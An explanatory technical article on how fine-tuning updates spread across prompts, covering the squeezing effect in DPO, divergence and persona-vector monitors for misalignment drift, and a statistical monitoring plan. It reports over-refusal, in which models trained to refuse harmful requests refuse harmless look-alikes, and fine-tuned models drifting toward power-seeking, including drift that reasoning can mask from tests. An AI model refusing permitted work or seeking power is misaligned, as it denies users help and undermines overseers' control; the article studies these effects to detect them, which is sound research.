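Fine-tuning consists of many small updates to the weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out how a single update on one example changes the model's answers to other prompts. If the model trains on prompt x with the target answer y*, the log-probability of answer y to another prompt x′ changes by roughly

Δ log p(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y*)

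where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a PhD thesis that extends the method to reinforcement learning, calls A normalisation, K similarity and G the prediction gap.

G is the model's probability for each possible token minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. It is large when the model predicts the training answer badly.

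K measures how much a weight update made for x also changes the model's raw scores for x′. It is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. A then converts the changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

Take a model that can begin its answer with only three words: "Sure", "Sorry" or "What". It is learning to refuse a harmful request, to which it now gives these words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The target is "Sorry", so G is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). The other prompt is a harmless question about killing a Python process, where the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Let η be 0.1 and K be 5. (K is really a matrix, but one number is enough here.)

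The raw scores for the harmless question change by −0.1 × 5 × G, which comes to −0.35, +0.40 and −0.05. The average of these changes, weighted by the current probabilities, is −0.30. Subtracting that average from each one gives changes in log-probability of −0.05, +0.70 and +0.25. A rise of 0.70 doubles a probability, so the chance of refusing the harmless question goes from 5% to about 10%, although the model never trained on that question. With a K of 0.5, the chance would rise only to 5.4%.

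An update also has less effect as the model learns. Once the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.99 on the harmful request, the gap for that word has shrunk from −0.8 to −0.01, and the same update has about an eightieth of its earlier effect.

Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Fours and nines look alike, so training on one raised the probability of the other. For example, the network gave "9" some extra probability when the picture showed a 4.

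The formula is accurate only for one small training step. To explain a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative similarity between prompts stays fairly stable, an assumption they checked in their experiments. They did not study perturbed data, but a misspelt prompt and its clean version probably have a high K, which would explain why what the model learns from one carries over to the other.

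### Following several kinds of answer

Ren and Sutherland then tracked these effects in models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples and chose 500 of the prompts as probes. They prepared several kinds of answer for each probe and measured the average log-probability of each kind after every 25 updates.

| Answer to the probe prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
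|---|---|
| The stored training answer | Rises throughout |
| A rewording of the stored answer | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A worse answer to the same question | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The stored answer to a different training question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| The stored answer with its words shuffled | Falls throughout |

The formula accounts for all five patterns. At first, learning the stored answer also raises the probability of similar answers. As the prediction gap shrinks, this effect weakens, and probability shifts from similar answers to the stored one. Shuffled text is too different from the stored answer for this effect to raise its probability at any point.

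The fourth row shows a possible side effect, in which the model becomes more likely to answer one question with material from another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations after fine-tuning. However, a rise in log-probability doesn't mean that the model will give such an answer. A whole answer can go from a log-probability of −150 to −140 and still have almost no chance of appearing.

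These probes take little compute because the model only scores existing text instead of generating new text. But they can't detect a kind of answer that nobody thought to include, and they require access to the model's probabilities.

### The squeezing effect

Some training methods also lower the probability of certain answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Irpan and colleagues tried against sycophancy, does this to the rejected answer in each pair. Ren and Sutherland found that when an answer is already unlikely, lowering its probability further shifts most of the freed probability to whichever answer was already most likely, and other reasonable answers can lose probability too. They call this the squeezing effect.

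The table shows one large update that penalises word D. Such an update raises every other word's raw score in proportion to that word's current probability.

| Word | Probability before | Change in raw score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +0.80 | 89.0% |
| B | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| C | 4% | +0.04 | 2.1% |
| D (penalised) | 1% | −0.99 | 0.2% |

D had only one percentage point to lose, but A gained nine, mostly at the expense of B and C.

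In Ren and Sutherland's DPO experiments, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, including rewordings of the preferred answers. To find where the probability had gone, they measured the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position. The sum over an answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. The most likely token is not necessarily a good one, and the researchers suggest that some models start to repeat phrases after DPO because probability concentrates on the most likely tokens.

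Their counterintuitive remedy was to first fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer so unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one prepared in the usual way, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% of comparisons when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude was.

In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead weakened the penalty on answers to which the model already gave a low probability. Their 72-billion-parameter model, which answers questions about images, scored 89.6 on MMBench, compared with 84.9 after ordinary DPO. They also tracked the log-probabilities of good and bad held-out answers to decide when to stop training, but the benchmark result doesn't show how much this monitoring helped.

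Ordinary fine-tuning on garbled instructions doesn't use rejected answers, so squeezing is mainly a concern for robustness training that uses DPO or a similar method. A developer can check for squeezing by logging the probabilities of the most likely token and the preferred answer.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula to explain over-refusal. If K is high between a harmful request and a similar but harmless one, training the model to refuse the first also makes it more likely to refuse the second, as in the Python process example.

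They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. K is far too large to compute in full, so they estimated it from the most likely first tokens of the answer and a subset of the weights. The similarity between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes was already high at the start of training and stayed high.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the probability of refusing by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of refusal openings. In the smallest model, this sum reached about 10% for a request to describe a hurricane, even though general response quality held up. Tracking the sum can give an earlier warning than counting actual refusals. It is only a rough index, because the list includes both "I'm not able" and longer phrases that begin with those words, so the longer phrases are counted twice. The list also includes "No", which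 can open a helpful answer.

The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a short stage before ordinary safety training. It uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The model is trained to move the two groups' internal vectors apart in a middle layer and to bring the vectors within each group closer together. The later layers stay fixed during this stage.

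| Model | Look-alikes answered: OR-Bench (%) | Look-alikes answered: PHTest (%) | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 → 83 | 75 → 86 | 72 → 81 | 59 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 → 71 | 80 → 91 | 95 → 94 | 71 → 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59 → 85 | 85 → 90 | 93 → 91 | 61 → 59 |

(The arrows run from safety training alone to safety training after the extra stage. Two later tables in the paper give 93% instead of 83% for the first model on OR-Bench, but 83% is closer to the 80% that two language-model judges found.)

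All three models answered many more harmless requests, and the two larger ones became only slightly less safe. The results on XSTest were better still, but they are not a fair test because the 250 look-alikes used in training came from XSTest.

Adding the same look-alikes to the ordinary safety data helped much less. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's OR-Bench score to 53% and left Llama's at 59%. This counts against Irpan and colleagues' expectation that such examples would solve over-refusal, although 250 examples among 21,000 may have been too few.

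The extra stage took less than a minute on one graphics processor, but it lowered Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, from 45% to 39%. For both larger models, a judge also preferred the answers produced after ordinary safety training, and those produced after the extra stage won only about 46% of comparisons.

The measured similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes fell, which supports the explanation. The paper's proof that separating the vectors must reduce K is less convincing, because one step relies on the product of two vectors' lengths being no larger than their inner product, when in fact it is never smaller. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an inner product of 0, but the product of their lengths is 1.

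### Distance from the starting model

A developer who doesn't know which side effect to expect can measure how much the model's predictions have changed overall. The usual measure is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p₀ · ln(p₀/p), where p₀ is the starting model's probability for each possible next token and p is the checkpoint's. The divergence is averaged over a fixed set of prompts and answers.

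In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether divergence on the new task's prompts predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned many versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image network, where they could measure more precisely, it explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% and measures of activation change explained 52% to 55%.

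These results are useful because the developer doesn't need to list the abilities that might suffer. But the relationship does not always hold. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but on a biomedical dataset, greater divergence often went with less forgetting of how to follow instructions. It had only six results for each combination of model and task, so neither pattern is certain. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness both fell as divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models.

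Divergence also doesn't show what kind of change occurred, so a harmless change in style can produce a slightly larger value than a change in refusals. If a model used to open half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and now opens 60% with one and 40% with the other, the divergence is 0.020. If its chance of refusing doubles from 5% to 10%, the divergence is 0.017.

Measuring divergence takes one pass of the model over each stored text and doesn't require generating or judging new answers. Developers can also add the divergence to the loss as a penalty. In *Objective Matters* (2026), models trained with such a penalty showed almost no change on tests of dark personality traits. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data caused modest changes, most of which were too small to distinguish from chance.

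### Persona vectors

Persona vectors indicate what kind of change in behaviour is occurring. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 as directions inside a model that correspond to character traits. To find the direction for a trait, a researcher averages the model's internal vectors when it shows the trait and subtracts their average when it doesn't.

Nghiem and colleagues tracked seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired every prompt with 30 questions. At every checkpoint, they averaged the vectors from 115 neutral prompts and measured how far that average had moved along each direction. For instance, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average moves from (1, 2) to (2, 2), its position along the direction goes from 2.2 to 2.8, a shift of 0.6.

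They trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these shifts and tested it on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | False alarms on safe checkpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0 | 2.0 |
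| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Seven traits together | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The last row somewhat overstates the monitor's performance because it comes from the best of three statistical models. Using the same seven traits, the simplest of the three missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. The monitor also gave little advance warning. In four of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour appeared. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in four.

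The readings are hard to interpret without a control. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026; not the Kaplan who ran the experiments on forgotten facts) fine-tuned two models on medical questions with correct answers, harmful answers or a mixture. Training on correct answers alone shifted Qwen3.5-9B's power-seeking reading, and harmful answers added a further shift about half that size. Yet the model trained on correct answers did not behave any worse. Robustness training could likewise shift the reading without making behaviour worse.

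The main drawback of Nghiem and colleagues' monitor is that it must be calibrated on earlier training runs with known rates of misalignment, including dangerous ones. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, and recalibrating it reduced the share missed to 16.4%.

The directions can also change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that they shifted during a model's original training and settled near the end. Fine-tuning starts after that point, so using fixed directions is more reasonable. But a developer should extract them from the model about to be fine-tuned, not an earlier version.

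### Refusals and answer length at each checkpoint

The most direct method is to have each checkpoint answer the same prompts. Lu and colleagues did this to track refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B. As ordinary safety training progressed, the model refused more harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests resembling them that it answered fell sharply. When the model first underwent contrastive refinement, that share stayed high throughout safety training.

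Fine-tuning on unperturbed data can also reduce refusals. In Kaplan's experiments, fine-tuning on correct medical advice reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

The method of counting refusals also affects the result. On one set of harmless requests, Lu and colleagues' ordinary safety-trained model answered 75% according to a search for refusal phrases and 84% according to GPT-4o. A developer therefore has to use the same method for all checkpoints and models.

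Answer length can be measured from answers that have already been generated. In Kaplan's study, it revealed a change in Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. The original model almost never used up its 8,000-token limit without answering. After fine-tuning on correct advice, this happened at least once on 30% of the test prompts, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. Kaplan notes that this shows that the model has changed but not how. Average length might not reveal such a change if most answers became shorter while a few ran to the limit.

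A model's reasoning can hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan measured how often models declined to seek more power or resources than a task required. With reasoning on, a version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers declined only 1.2 points less often than its clean-trained control, a difference within the margin of error. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. If users can switch a model's reasoning off, the developer needs to test it with reasoning on and off.

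### A monitoring plan for one run

Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter chat model on instructions with typos. The developer would first plan six runs instead of one. Three would train on the misspelt instructions, each with a different random seed, and three controls would train on the correctly spelt instructions with the same seeds and order of examples.

The developer finalises the test prompts before training begins and keeps them out of the training data. A reasonable set has 200 harmful requests, 200 harmless requests that resemble them, and 200 ordinary requests. Each request has a correctly spelt and a misspelt version, because a side effect may appear only when there are typos.

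| What to log | Measured on | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 500 clean examples and misspelt copies | Every 100 updates | Behaviour on other tasks |
| Log-probability of several kinds of answer | The same 500 prompts | Every 100 updates | Answers nobody included |
| Divergence from the starting model | Ordinary requests with stored answers | Every 100 updates | The kind of change |
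| Refusal rate | Harmful requests and look-alikes | Five checkpoints | Evasive answers, unless the judge catches them |
| Answer length and share cut off | Ordinary requests | Five checkpoints | Quality |
| Accuracy and calibration error | Standard benchmarks | Start and end | Anything in between |

The first three rows require no new answers. The next two require 1,200 answers per checkpoint, or 36,000 for five checkpoints in each of the six runs. Persona vectors are worth adding if the developer has already calibrated them for this model. CKA is optional, since a low value is only a reason to test behaviour more widely.

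How large a gap in refusal rate can 200 prompts detect? Kaplan uses a common standard, the smallest gap that a test would find 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. This is about 2.8 standard errors. If two models answered different sets of 200 prompts and refused about 10% and 20% of them, the standard error would be

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) = 0.035

and 2.8 times this is 0.099. The test could therefore detect a rise from 10% to 20%, but would probably miss a rise from 10% to 15%.

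Giving both models the same prompts makes the test more sensitive, because only the prompts on which they differ contribute to the gap between their refusal rates. If g is that gap and d is the share of prompts that one model refuses and the other answers, the standard error of g over 200 prompts is √((d − g²)/200).

| Prompts on which the models differ | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 4 points |
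| 10% | About 6 points |
| 20% | About 9 points |

In the middle row, the models differ on 20 prompts, so a gap of six points means that the perturbed model refuses 16 of them and the control refuses the other four. The smallest gap detectable with Kaplan's 35 refusal questions was 11 to 23 points. Precision improves with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the detectable gap takes four times as many. With 200 questions of the same kind, the smallest detectable gap would be about 5 to 10 points, which agrees with the table.

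These figures allow for chance variation in the prompts and answers, but not in the training, which is why each model is trained with three seeds. If the perturbed model refuses 5, 6 and 7 points more look-alikes than its control in the three pairs of runs, the average gap is 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 8.5. Gaps of 1, 5 and 12 points have the same average, but their interval is about −8 to 20, so they are not good evidence of any effect.

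The developer should also sample every model's answers twice and compare the two sets. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this check on 40 versions of the models, and only two showed a significant difference on the power-seeking test, the number expected by chance.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The developer should choose the main comparison in advance, such as refusals of clean look-alikes at the final checkpoint. An alarm at an earlier checkpoint is a reason to repeat the test on new prompts before stopping the run.
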